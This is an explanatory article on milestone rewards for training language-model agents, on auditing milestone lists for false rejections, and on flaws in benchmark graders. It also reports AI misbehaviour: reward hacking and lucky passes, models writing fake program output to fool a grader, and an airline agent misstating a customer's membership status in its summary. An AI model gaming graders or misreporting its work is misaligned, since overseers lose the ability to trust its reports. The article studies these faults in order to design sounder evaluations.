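# Agents that learn the annotated route instead of any valid route to a goal

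## Milestones, rewards and a task with three valid routes

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by acting in an environment, such as a web browser, a phone or a code repository. At each step the model reads what is on the screen or in the file, writes some text, and picks an action, such as clicking a button, filling in a field or running a command. The environment changes, and the cycle repeats until the model stops or hits a step limit. The full sequence of actions and observations in one attempt is called a run, or a trajectory in technical papers.

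Developers teach agents such tasks largely by reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, interviewed people at AI laboratories and at the start-ups that sell them training tasks. In the usual setup they describe, each task pairs a written instruction with a grader. The model attempts the task in an environment such as a working copy of a travel site or a spreadsheet program. The grader, which may be an automatic test or another language model with a marking scheme, scores the attempt. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The first tasks were in mathematics and programming. The interviewees now see strong growth in office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, and growing interest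 in tasks with many steps.

The simplest grader is an outcome check, which tests at the end of a run whether the agent reached the goal, for example whether the software passes its tests or the right product is in the basket. Successful runs get the same score whether or not they took the expected path. But the check provides little information, because it returns only one number for the whole run, and the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) reports that agent runs take from 10 to more than 100 turns.

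### Learning from a single score

A widely used training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), turns scores into learning by comparison. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm sets each run's reward against the rewards of the whole group. The result is the run's advantage: how much better it scored than the average of comparable runs. In GRPO the formula is

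A = (R − μ) / σ

where R is the run's reward, μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Training makes runs with a positive advantage more likely and runs with a negative advantage less likely, a rule that *COPO* (2025) sets out in the same plain terms.

Suppose the model attempts a task eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful run has an advantage of about +1.73. Each of the six failed runs has an advantage of about −0.58, whether the agent did nothing useful or did everything except the last step.

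Advantage is measured relative to the group's average reward, so a good run can have a negative advantage. A reward of 0.6 gives a positive advantage when the group averages 0.3 and a negative one when it averages 0.8. If a grader gives two correct runs different scores, training may therefore push the agent away from the lower-scoring one.

If all eight runs fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the rewards. The people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore want a task to yield at least one success in 64 or 128 runs. Success rates quickly fall below this level as tasks get longer. If a task has 20 parts and the agent has an independent 0.8 probability of getting each one right, it completes the whole task about once in 87 runs. With 30 parts, it does so about once in 800.

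*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how strong the useful part of each training update is relative to its random noise. With a reward only at the end, this ratio shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2), where n is the number of intermediate results a solution needs and p is the chance of reaching each one once its prerequisites are in place. The ratio therefore decays exponentially with the length of the task. Fu and colleagues also trained a small model on synthetic mathematics problems of increasing length. With end-only reward, it solved 68% of problems at length 8 but only 8% at length 16. Rewarding each intermediate result gave no advantage at length 8, where the model solved 65%, but raised the share solved at length 16 to 42%.

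Besides the scarcity of successful runs, a second problem is that GRPO gives every step of a run the same advantage. *FIPO* (2026) contrasts this with older methods that estimate a separate value for each step. If an agent makes ten correct moves and one fatal mistake, GRPO discourages all eleven. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. At the worst point in training, more than 40% of the actions that the agent repeated in the same situation across runs earned credit in one run and blame in another, depending on what happened later. The paper also found that 39% of runs completed at least one part of the chore but failed at the end and earned nothing.

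### Paying for progress

A milestone, or checkpoint, is an intermediate condition that earns reward or partial credit when a run meets it. Adding milestone rewards to the reward for reaching the goal is called reward shaping. When every run in a group fails, the runs that made progress still earn more reward than those that made none, so the advantages are no longer all zero.

Wang, Yan and colleagues' BEACON method is a good example of current practice. A detector checks each run for verifiable changes in the environment, such as the agent picking up an object or finishing heating it in the household simulation. The algorithm splits the run into segments at these milestones. Every action in a segment that ends in a milestone earns some reward, discounted by 5% for each step between the action and the milestone, so an action five steps before it earns about 77% of the full amount. Actions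 after the last milestone reached earn none of this reward.

BEACON then computes two advantages and adds them. One is the ordinary GRPO advantage, based on the outcome of the whole run. The other compares an action's reward with the average only among runs that reached the same milestone, so that a mistake at step 25 no longer counts against a good action at step 3. This comparison assumes, as the paper states, that once the agent has reached a milestone, what happens next depends on its current state and hardly at all on how it got there. The assumption is plausible for picking up a mug, but weaker where an early segment uses up time or supplies that a later one needs.

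With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, very small by current standards, BEACON succeeded on 91.4% of the household chores, against 72.8% for GRPO. On the long chores, the rates were 92.9% and 53.5%. Those two rates call for some caution because they are identical to the paper's figures for a single type of chore, fetching two objects, so the long category probably contains nothing else. The experiments also used one random seed and 128 test episodes. But the gap between the methods is wide, and BEACON also did better in a simulated web shop (75.6% against 56.8%) and in a set of virtual science experiments (45.3% against 21.1%).

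The same paper also tested changes to the milestone list. Success fell to 74.2%, barely above GRPO, when the researchers put the milestones at random points in the run, but only to 82.8% when they deleted half of the real milestones. Placement therefore matters a great deal, and a short list of good milestones gives much of the benefit.

Other teams report similar gains. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used milestone rewards to raise a 12-billion-parameter model's score on a set of web tasks from 6.4% to 43.0%. Most of that gain may come from training on the tasks at all, rather than from the milestone rewards. A better comparison is the best earlier open model, which scored 38.4%, though it started from a different base. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026)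 tested the effect of removing intermediate rewards in machine-learning engineering, where an agent builds and tunes predictive models. When only a correctly formatted submission and the top performance tier earned reward, the share of tasks on which a 30-billion-parameter model won a medal fell from 27.3% to 13.6%.

### Where a milestone list comes from

People can write the list of milestones by marking the important steps in a task they have carried out themselves, or by writing a detector for each environment, as the BEACON team did. Step-by-step human feedback is expensive, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, say it is also prone to bias and reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what it was for. A stronger model can also write the list in advance, as a plan. The Google DeepMind team had Gemini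 2.5 Pro propose subgoals from the instruction and the current state of the website.

The remaining source of milestones is successful runs. Fu and colleagues take their intermediate results from a single reference solution per problem, while *MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers milestones from groups of successful and failed runs. In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026), whose agents operate phone apps, a language model extracts an initial list of milestones from one successful run and revises it when the agent finds a better path.

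Taking milestones from one recorded solution is easy, and the recording proves that the task is possible. But it mixes steps the task requires with steps the person happened to take. The annotator may have scrolled through a list because the search box was out of sight, or opened a page out of habit. Telling the required steps from the incidental ones takes a second solution or some thought about the task itself. The revisions in the phone-app system exist for this reason. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to use a search bar where the earlier run had scrolled.

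### The address task

In an invented example, an agent works in the order system of an online shop. Its only instruction is to change the delivery address on order 1042 and notify the customer. The system has an orders page with a list that staff can filter by customer, a search box, and a command tool that can do the same work without opening any page. The notice to the customer contains only a link to the order.

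An employee carries out the task once while the system records it. That recording is the annotated route, and it yields five milestones:

- m1: the orders page is open
- m2: the agent has filtered the list by customer
- m3: order 1042 is open
- m4: the new address is saved
- m5: the customer has received the notice

The final outcome check tests only whether order 1042 has the new address and whether the notice has been sent. There are four runs of the task.

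| Run | What the agent does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | Opens the orders page, filters the list by customer, opens order 1042, saves the new address, notifies the customer | Succeeds |
| B | Opens the orders page, finds the order through the search box, notifies the customer, then saves the new address | Succeeds |
| C | Issues one command that saves the address and then sends the notice | Succeeds |
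| D | Opens the orders page, filters the list by customer, opens order 1042, then stops | Fails |

Runs A, B and C are all valid routes because each reaches the goal without breaking any requirement of the task. Run B sends the notice before changing the address, but this is valid because the notice links to the order instead of quoting the address, and the link leads to the right address once the agent has saved the change. If the notice had contained the address itself, run B would have given the customer false information. Run C skips the pages, which the instruction doesn't require the agent to visit. Run D is identical to run A until it stops, but it leaves the customer's parcel on its way to the old address.

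A milestone list like this can mark a valid run as wrong or incomplete because it takes a different route, an error usually called false rejection. In an evaluation, false rejections make an agent look worse than it is. They do more damage in training, where an advantage compares a run's reward with a baseline. If a shorter valid route scores below that baseline, the agent may learn to avoid it.

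The list can also reward passing checkpoints more than finishing. Fu and colleagues point out that a run that collects many intermediate results and then fails can get a higher reward than a run that reaches the goal by another path. The problem also occurs in practice. When Wang, Yan and colleagues removed the whole-run advantage from BEACON and kept only the comparison between segments, success on the household chores fell from 91.4% to 23.4%.

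The last fault is surface imitation, in which the agent copies how the annotated steps look but not the behaviour that makes them serve the goal. An agent trained on the address task might filter the list, open the order, type the new address into the form and report that the job is complete, without ever pressing save. Milestone rewards do not necessarily cause this. In the household simulation, a model that learned by copying expert runs reached 43% success, while BEACON with reward only at the milestones reached 81%. These results show that BEACON outperformed a model trained to copy the expert. They do not establish Wang, Yan and colleagues' conclusion that their agent discovered better strategies than the expert's, because a success rate alone does not show which steps the agent took or why.

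## Measuring how many valid runs a milestone list marks down

A designer can test a milestone list for false rejections before training anything on it, because the outcome check judges every run separately. If a run passes the outcome check but misses a milestone, one of the two results may be wrong. In an audit, the designer counts these disagreements and works out which result to correct.

### The audit, step by step

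The designer first collects a pool of successful runs by having agents attempt the tasks many times and keeping the runs that pass the outcome check. An agent that has already trained on the milestone list will mostly follow the annotated route, because that route earned the most reward, so the audit will find few misses even if the list is bad. Several different models, none of them trained on the list, give a wider sample of the valid routes. The models also need every tool that the trained agent will have. Without the command tool, for example, no agent could produce run C of the address task.

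The designer then applies the milestone list to the pool, using the same detectors and order rule as the training program, and notes which milestones each run misses. The number of runs that miss each milestone is as useful as the total. In the address task, runs B and C both skip m2 (filtering the list by customer), so m2 is the first milestone to question.

Suppose that 25 of 100 successful runs miss at least one milestone. The pool is only a sample of what agents might do, so 25% is an estimate. Wilson's formula, a standard way to put a confidence interval around a proportion, is

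(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share (0.25), n is the number of runs (100) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 18% to 34%. With 100 misses in 400 runs, the interval narrows to about 21% to 29%. The extra 300 runs would rarely change the decision, since even 18% is a good reason to look hard at the list. Low counts are more deceptive. A designer who finds no misses in 30 runs still can't rule out a true rate of nearly 10%.

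The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, but a hundred runs on five tasks are not, because one task with an awkward milestone can produce all 25 misses. It is better to spread the pool over many tasks, with a few runs on each.

Somebody then has to read the 25 runs, because a miss can have three causes:

- The run took a valid alternative route, as B and C did.
- The checker made an error. For example, the agent opened order 1042 in a second browser tab while the detector for m3 watched only the first.
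- The run was a lucky pass, which satisfied the outcome check without doing the task properly. An agent that overwrites the address on every order the customer has placed would pass the check in the address task, which looks only at order 1042.

A valid alternative route calls for a change to the milestone, a checker error for a change to the detector, and a lucky pass for a stricter outcome check. If the reader finds 17 valid alternatives, 5 checker errors and 3 lucky passes, removing the lucky passes, which were never valid runs, reduces the pool from 100 runs to 97. The 22 remaining rejections are all false, so the false rejection rate is 22 in 97, or 23%. Valid alternative routes account for 17 of the 97, or about 18%.

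Reading only the runs that missed a milestone is not enough. Some of the 75 runs with full marks may be lucky passes, so the reader should sample those too. The outcome check may also reject valid runs, which then never enter the pool, so the reader should sample the failed runs as well. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, similarly advises reading the transcripts of failed runs to see whether the agent made a real mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution.

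### A test of generated subgoals

Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar audit on the subgoals that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for MiRA, their milestone-reward method for web agents. For a validation set of runs, they compared the subgoals each run completed with whether the run succeeded.

Completing every subgoal predicted success with a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.60. This means about one in five runs that completed every subgoal still failed, and about 40% of successful runs missed at least one subgoal.

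The paper gives these figures as proportions. The smallest counts that fit both them and the combined F1 score of 0.68 are 63 successful runs, of which 38 completed every subgoal and 25 missed at least one. If those were the real counts, the 95% interval for the share of successful runs that missed a subgoal would be about 29% to 52%.

Wang and colleagues say the misses occur because the agent occasionally finds valid paths around a milestone. Two successes in five is more than occasional, and the figures alone can't confirm the explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the subgoals and checked whether the agent completed them. Recall would fall in the same way if a subgoal was unnecessary, if the checker overlooked a completed subgoal, or if the agent took a real alternative route.

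The test probably makes the subgoals look better than they are, for two reasons. The agent that produced the runs had already trained with MiRA, so it had some reason to follow the subgoals. The researchers also used this validation to revise the examples in the prompt, and kept the version that worked best. There might well be more misses on new tasks with an agent that hadn't trained with MiRA.

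Even so, the fraction of subgoals completed was a good measure of progress. Its AUROC was 0.84, meaning that a randomly chosen successful run had a higher fraction than a randomly chosen failed run about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. The probability of success also rose with each additional subgoal completed. A milestone list can therefore separate successful runs from failed ones quite well while still scoring some successful runs below others. Which property matters more depends on which runs the training method compares. In a group made up mostly of successes, much of the training signal comes from score differences among the successful runs.

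A designer whose agents never succeed has no successful runs to audit, but can compare the milestone list with one written by an expert. In *DynSTEER*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for a system that generates several plans for a task and keeps the milestones that appear in most of them. On ToolSandbox, a benchmark of tool use, 84% of the tool operations in the generated lists also appeared in the experts' lists, and the generated lists covered 82% of the experts' operations. This is weaker evidence than an audit because an expert may also mistake a habit for a requirement, whereas a successful run that skips a step proves that the step was unnecessary.

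### What audits of benchmarks have found

Benchmark builders have studied false rejection for longer than designers of milestone rewards have. Much of the benchmark evidence concerns faults unrelated to the route an agent takes, so its figures don't directly apply to a milestone list.

The clearest and oldest evidence about routes comes from *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024), which scored web agents on 90 tasks, both offline and online. In the offline test, the agent worked on saved copies of web pages and succeeded at a task only if every step matched the action a human annotator had recorded. In the online test, the agent worked on the live website and a person judged whether it had completed the task. The paper's agent, SeeAct, scored 3.3% offline and 37.8% online. When people translated its written plans into clicks, it scored 13.3%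 offline and 51.1% online.

The researchers attribute the gap mainly to tasks with several workable plans, only one of which was recorded. That is probably right, but part of the gap arises because a single wrong click fails the task offline, while an agent on a live site can notice the mistake and go back. When the researchers tolerated one wrong step, SeeAct's offline score rose from 3.3% to 12.2%. They also replaced some tasks that no longer worked on the live sites.

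The offline test, which measured how well agents matched the recorded steps, also distorted their ranking. A small model fine-tuned on annotated tasks scored 4.4% offline, one task ahead of SeeAct, but online it scored 8.9%, far behind SeeAct.

Software benchmarks have a related fault, in which tests require incidental details of one recorded solution. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The agent edits the code, and the grader runs tests from the original human fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaws they reported.

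The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced specific implementation details and so rejected working solutions. In 18.8%, the tests required functions that weren't in the problem description. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws. One test imports a function called get_annotation, a name that the original programmer happened to use but that isn't in the description. A solution that fixes the problem but names its function differently fails before the test checks what the code does.

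Requiring the name get_annotation does the same harm as requiring milestone m2 in the address task, because each makes an arbitrary choice in one recorded solution mandatory. But the SWE-bench tests check only the finished code, not the order in which the agent wrote it, so the 35.5% measures over-specific requirements for results, not rejected routes. That figure also comes from problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are bound to be common. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems.

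A third fault lies in how the grader reads an answer. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts label 1,302 runs by web agents on five benchmarks and compared the labels with the benchmarks' own rules. The experts judged 83.8% of the runs that the rules passed to be successful. But the rules rejected 44.1% of the runs that the experts judged successful. For an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o on the WebArena benchmark, the success rate was 25.6% under the rules and 42.3% under the experts' labels.

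These rejections may be unrelated to the route. In the researchers' example, a user asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent answers in a full sentence that it is Acadia National Park, and the rule fails the run because it accepts only the bare name. This fault in the outcome check still affects a milestone audit, because the pool contains only runs that pass the outcome check. With such a check, the pool would lack almost half of the valid runs, and about 16 in every 100 runs in it would be failures.

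A single benchmark score can reflect several causes. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% and later 95%. Anthropic cites the jump as an example of the effect of grading bugs and a restrictive scaffold, the software that runs the model and carries out its commands.

About two-thirds of the gain came from the scaffold and one-third from the grading. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* explains that the score rose from 42.2% to 77.8% when the benchmark's developers replaced their own scaffold with Anthropic's Claude Code, and to 95.5% when they corrected the grading (exact figures from their leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*).

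Some grading errors arose because the accepted ranges for numerical answers were too narrow, so tiny rounding differences counted as mistakes. Others arose because instructions had more than one reasonable reading. Opus 4.5 also often used a correct technique that the developers had not expected, and only the grading errors this caused concern routes. The developers regraded eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth, which depended on a dataset that is no longer online.

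They also noticed that these errors had been much less apparent when the best agents scored around 20%. Weak agents rarely get far enough to find the unexpected solutions that strong agents often find. An audit of a milestone list therefore goes out of date as the agent improves, and a designer should repeat it during training with new runs.

### Who should read the runs

Reading runs is slow, but a second reader for the doubtful cases is worth the time because even experts disagree. Lù and colleagues report that when a second expert labelled the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs, the two experts agreed on whether a run had succeeded in 89.3% of cases. If readers judging runs that missed a milestone agree about as often, two of them will differ on two or three runs out of 25.

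Language models are an alternative to the rules, but in that 2025 study they made the opposite error and passed runs that had failed. None of the 12 model judges had a precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the runs they passed were failures. They tended to accept what the agent wrote about its own progress. In one run, the user had asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent put the right product in the basket and stopped, but the judge recorded a purchase. A judge with this weakness would label many lucky passes and failures as valid alternatives, and the designer would then remove milestones that the task needs. Models have improved a lot since then, so the 70% figure is out of date, but a designer should still check any model judge against some human verdicts.

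A later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, combined the two kinds of reader. It covered SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as the successor to SWE-bench Verified. An automatic filter first read the instructions, tests and attempted solutions for 731 tasks and flagged 286. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task.

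The engineers judged 34.1% of all tasks broken, while the agents and their researcher judged 27.4% broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The reviews differed most on tests so thin that incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The automatic review was thus more likely to miss lucky-pass faults, so human readers should spend some of their time on runs that passed.

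### What a false rejection does in training

Suppose the designer of the address task gives a reward of 1 for success plus one-fifth for each milestone, and counts milestones only in sequence. The count stops at the first milestone a run doesn't meet in order, so run B gets credit only for m1, and run C, which never opens the orders page, gets no milestone credit. The four runs form one group, and the table gives each run's reward minus the group average. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the advantages but not their signs.

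| Run | Succeeds | Milestones counted | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if only success pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 5 | 2.0 | +0.8 | +0.25 |
| B | Yes | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | +0.25 |
| C | Yes | 0 | 1.0 | −0.2 | +0.25 |
| D | No | 3 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.75 |

The average reward is 1.2, so run C has an advantage of −0.2 even though it succeeded, and training will make it rarer. If only success were rewarded, the average would be 0.75 and C would have an advantage of +0.25, the same as A and B. Giving partial credit only to failed runs would also remove the difference between A and C.

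The effect grows over several rounds because each update changes the runs that the agent produces next. In a simplified model, the agent starts by choosing among the four routes with equal probability. Each round multiplies the probability of each route by e raised to its advantage, then rescales the four probabilities so that they add up to 1. After one round, the agent takes route A 48% of the time, which raises the average reward to 1.48. Route B's reward hasn't changed, but its advantage has fallen from 0 to −0.28, so training now discourages it too.

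After three rounds, the agent takes route A 87% of the time, B 8%, C 4% and D 1%. If the reward depends only on success, it takes A, B and C 33% of the time each and D less than 2%. The success rate is 98% to 99% in both cases, so the designer would not see the problem there. But when the agent takes C only 4% of the time, about 30% of groups of eight attempts include it, compared with 96% when C has a one-third share. The agent therefore has little chance to discover that C is useful, even if the designer later corrects the reward. Real training is much noisier and the model generalizes between routes, so the speed of this drift is only illustrative.

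In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained two small language models on sums of decimal numbers with a deliberately faulty grader. In one condition, the grader rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark for displayed formulas. The models first stopped using the mark, then learned normally and ended with about the same accuracy as models trained with a perfect grader. *TinyV* (2025) also concludes that false rejections, which in its case come mostly from answers phrased in ordinary language, give misleading rewards and slow down learning.

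On this evidence, the harm from a false rejection looks temporary. But a formatting mark is easy to give up, because the models could still solve the sums in the same way without it. An agent that gives up run C loses a whole method of doing the task.

Accepting wrong answers did more damage than rejecting right ones. When the grader accepted answers close to the right number, nearly every wrong answer received the reward by about step 50, and learning stalled at a mediocre level. When it accepted any answer that contained the word "python", the models began to write fake program output and their accuracy fell almost to zero. A milestone that rejects some valid runs may therefore be less harmful than a looser one that the agent can satisfy without making progress.

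### Training on one route or on any route

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a controlled test of route-specific rewards in *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to operate simulated phone apps and compared two rewards. One rewarded any run that reached the goal. The other rewarded a run only if it also matched a single recorded sequence of operations, in the same order and on the same targets. The apps, data and tasks were identical, and the agent could take any route under either reward.

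Both versions then attempted the same 465 test tasks, in which any route to the goal counted. The agent rewarded for any route to the goal succeeded on 51.6%, and the agent rewarded only for the recorded route succeeded on 41.1%. The untrained model had succeeded on 38.7%. Restricting the reward to one route therefore eliminated about four-fifths of the gain from training.

In one group of eight attempts at deleting an alarm, for example, six deleted it through its editing screen, one deleted it with a long press on the alarm, and one failed. All seven successes took three actions, but only the long press matched the recording. Under the restricted reward, the long press had an advantage of +2.475, while the other six successes had −0.354, the same as the failure. Under the reward for any route, all seven successes had +0.354.

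In other groups, the restricted reward removed the signal entirely. For a question about the cost of a drive, six of the eight attempts were correct but clicked on a text field before typing, a step missing from the recording. All eight rewards were zero, so the model learned nothing from the six correct attempts. For a weather task, the restricted reward rejected all eight attempts even though all were valid. This did no harm, because eight equal rewards give no attempt an advantage under either rule. The number of false rejections is therefore a poor guide to the damage, which depends on whether the rejected successes shared a group with an accepted success or with a failure.

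The extra click on the text field also shows that strict matching can reject a run for a difference too trivial to count as another route. Some of the ten-point loss may come from such mismatches. Training was short, a single pass over 192 kinds of task, so the experiment can't show whether the restricted agent would have caught up with more training, as the arithmetic models did. Wang and colleagues used one model and one simulator, and they name replication as the next step.

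Unlike the usual milestone reward, the study's restricted version gave nothing for a success by another route. In the address task, run C still receives the full 1 for success and misses only the extra rewards. Added milestones should do less harm than the restricted version did, since C still earns more than D, but how much less is unknown. No published experiment appears to have trained the same agent on the same tasks with two lists of added milestones, one taken from a single recording and the other limited to steps that every valid route shares. Such an experiment would need to keep the number of milestones and the total reward equal, because a shorter list also gives less frequent feedback, which alone could slow learning.

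## Deciding whether the route is part of the task

In the phone-app experiment, the agent that had to match a recording learned much less than the agent that could take any route. But for some tasks, the route matters even when the result is right. If a shop's agent pays a refund without checking who asked for it, the database looks the same whether the caller was the customer or an impostor, so a check of the final database passes both runs. Before a designer deletes the milestones that successful runs miss, someone therefore has to decide which of them are part of the task.

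### Requirement, prohibition or habit

A requirement is a step that the people responsible for the task want done even if the result would look the same without it, such as verifying a customer's identity before a refund. A prohibition is an action they rule out regardless of the result, such as calling customers outside business hours. A habit is a step the annotator took without being asked to, such as filtering the list before opening the order. Only requirements and prohibitions justify a reward or penalty on the path itself, so skipping a habit should not lower a run's reward.

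A designer can sort each annotated step with four questions:

1. Would the task's owner accept a run that reached the right result without this step? The owner is whoever answers for the consequences (here the shop, not the annotator). If the answer is yes, the step is a habit.
2. If the answer is no, does the owner really object to the result? If so, the run was a lucky pass and calls for a stricter outcome check, not a milestone.
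3. If the objection stands even when the result is right, where is the rule written? If it is nowhere in the agent's instructions, the owner should add it before anyone grades on it.
4. What is the rule for? The check should cover every way of serving that purpose. "The agent has confirmed the customer's identity" allows a security question or a code sent by text message, while "the agent has clicked Verify" allows only what the annotator did.

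A recording shows what the annotator did but not what they avoided, so the designer has to look for prohibitions in the policy or ask about them.

In the address task, m4 (the new address is saved) and m5 (the customer has the notice) are the goal, and the outcome check already covers them. The other three milestones are habits, since run C succeeded without any of them. If the shop forbids staff to open other customers' orders, filtering the list by customer (m2) helps the agent comply, but it is still not required, because the rule concerns which orders the agent opens and run B obeyed it using the search box. The shop might also want proof that the request came from the customer. If the employee who made the recording had already spoken to the customer, the milestones would omit this check, which would be the most important requirement in the task.

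Some steps are necessities rather than rules or habits, such as logging in to a system that offers no other way in. Every successful run includes them, so they don't need to be enforced, though they may still help measure progress.

### What outcome checks let through

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measured how often successful agents break procedure. It used τ-bench, a benchmark in which the agent handles customer service for an airline or an online shop, with a written policy and access to a database, while another language model plays the customer. Three models attempted every task four times. Under the new standard, a run succeeded only if it passed the benchmark's own grader and six further checks judged by GPT-5. Four of these checks concern integrity: the agent's actions followed the policy, its statements about the policy were true, it had done what it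 told the customer it had done, and it reported data accurately. The other two are that it respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

| Model | Shop, benchmark's grader | Shop, with six checks | Airline, benchmark's grader | Airline, with six checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

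Depending on the model and the domain, 27% to 78% of the successes contained at least one violation. The checks also reversed the order of Kimi and Mistral in the shop. No model completed more than 24% of tasks cleanly in all four attempts.

In one airline run, a customer with a delayed flight claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the account, which listed an ordinary membership, but still described the customer as a Gold member in its summary when it handed the case to a human colleague. The run passed because the agent had looked up the account and left the database unchanged.

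The researchers read all 131 flagged successes in the airline domain and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, depending on the model. There were therefore few false alarms, but the judge may have missed other violations. More importantly for a designer of milestones, most of the faults lay in what the agent told the customer, not in the route. The judge found a breach of policy in the agent's actions or decisions in 50 of the 131 cases. The counts are consistent with 50 tasks and four attempts each, which gives 296 successes across the three models, so about one success in six involved such a breach. That is far too many for an airline, but well below the headline figures. The gate also treats trivial and serious slips alike, and the two policy checks require a written policy.

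### Penalizing the path

If outcome checks can't detect these violations, a reward based on outcomes can't discourage them, and may encourage them where a shortcut makes success more likely. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) propose keeping the outcome reward and adding penalties for bad moves. A program checks each action against fixed rules, using the state of the environment just before the action. It penalizes only the action that breaks a rule, and gives a small credit to an action that fulfils an obligation, such as checking a precondition. Li and Shi argue that checkers are better used this way than to reward progress, because a program can easily recognize a call made too early but can seldom tell whether an agent is getting closer to its goal.

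In simulated administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained on the outcome alone learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every run. With the penalties, agents followed the rules in almost every run and the success rate stayed high. Li and Shi then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, where the agent types real commands into a computer, and penalized destructive ones such as deleting whole directories. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per run. The agent also took more productive actions, about 13 per run against about 4 without the penalties, so violations didn't fall because it was doing less. It solved about 10% of the tasks, against 12% for outcome-only training, a difference within the noise. At such low success rates, the experiment can't show whether penalties would make a capable agent succeed less often.

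The paper gives four design rules. The penalty should target a specific action that a program can verify, never a lack of progress. The outcome reward should remain the main reason to act. Each penalty should come with a credit for the compliant action. Finally, the agent must sometimes take the compliant action during training, and neither the penalty nor the credit should be easy to game.

The second rule guards against what Li and Shi call the inaction trap. Suppose the address task gives a reward of 1 for success and deducts 0.5 for changing an address without an identity check. A careful success scores 1, a careless one scores 0.5 and doing nothing scores 0. Without the reward for success, the same three runs score 0, −0.5 and 0. Even a careful agent sometimes skips the check, so its average score is below zero and doing nothing scores best. When Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter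 model to prove theorems with only a penalty for failed steps, its success rate fell to about zero in all three training runs.

The fourth rule matters most for requirements. In another experiment, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. It never did this, even with the rule in its instructions, so it never earned the credit for it, and every method that relied on rewards alone ended at zero. One demonstration of the right behaviour raised success on new tasks to 100%. Rewards alone would also fail to teach an identity check that the agent never tries.

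Li and Shi also tried penalties on airline tasks in the style of τ-bench, and the result supports the distinction between rules and habits. Penalties based on generic good practice, such as confirming before a risky call, led the agent to stop making risky calls within a few rounds of training. Penalties based on rules from the airline's policy, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, did not cause this collapse, but they did no better than outcome-only training. However, Li and Shi compared the methods by the benchmark's reward, which misses many violations if Cao and colleagues are right, so the result is weak evidence of whether the agent's conduct improved.

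### The case against fixed steps

In its January 2026 guide, Anthropic advises against checking that an agent made a particular sequence of tool calls. It has found such tests too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches the designers did not foresee. It recommends that designers "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took".

The guide's example of a customer-service test, however, lists three required tool calls: one to verify the customer's identity, one to pay a refund of at most $100 and one to send a confirmation. This isn't a real contradiction, because the identity check is a requirement and the $100 limit is a prohibition, and neither restricts how the agent does the rest of the job. It is less clear whether the test should require the confirmation call, because a customer who received the confirmation through another tool would be just as well informed.

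In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) instead base the decision on difficulty. They recommend strict checks on steps for simple tasks with one best solution, and looser checks on the outcome for complex tasks, where an unexpected path may be correct. This is a reasonable guess at where false rejections will occur, but difficulty doesn't determine whether a step is necessary. Their example of a strict check fails an agent that answers a weather question without calling the web search tool. The task only requires a live source, so if the designers later add a weather service, the check will reject agents that use it instead.

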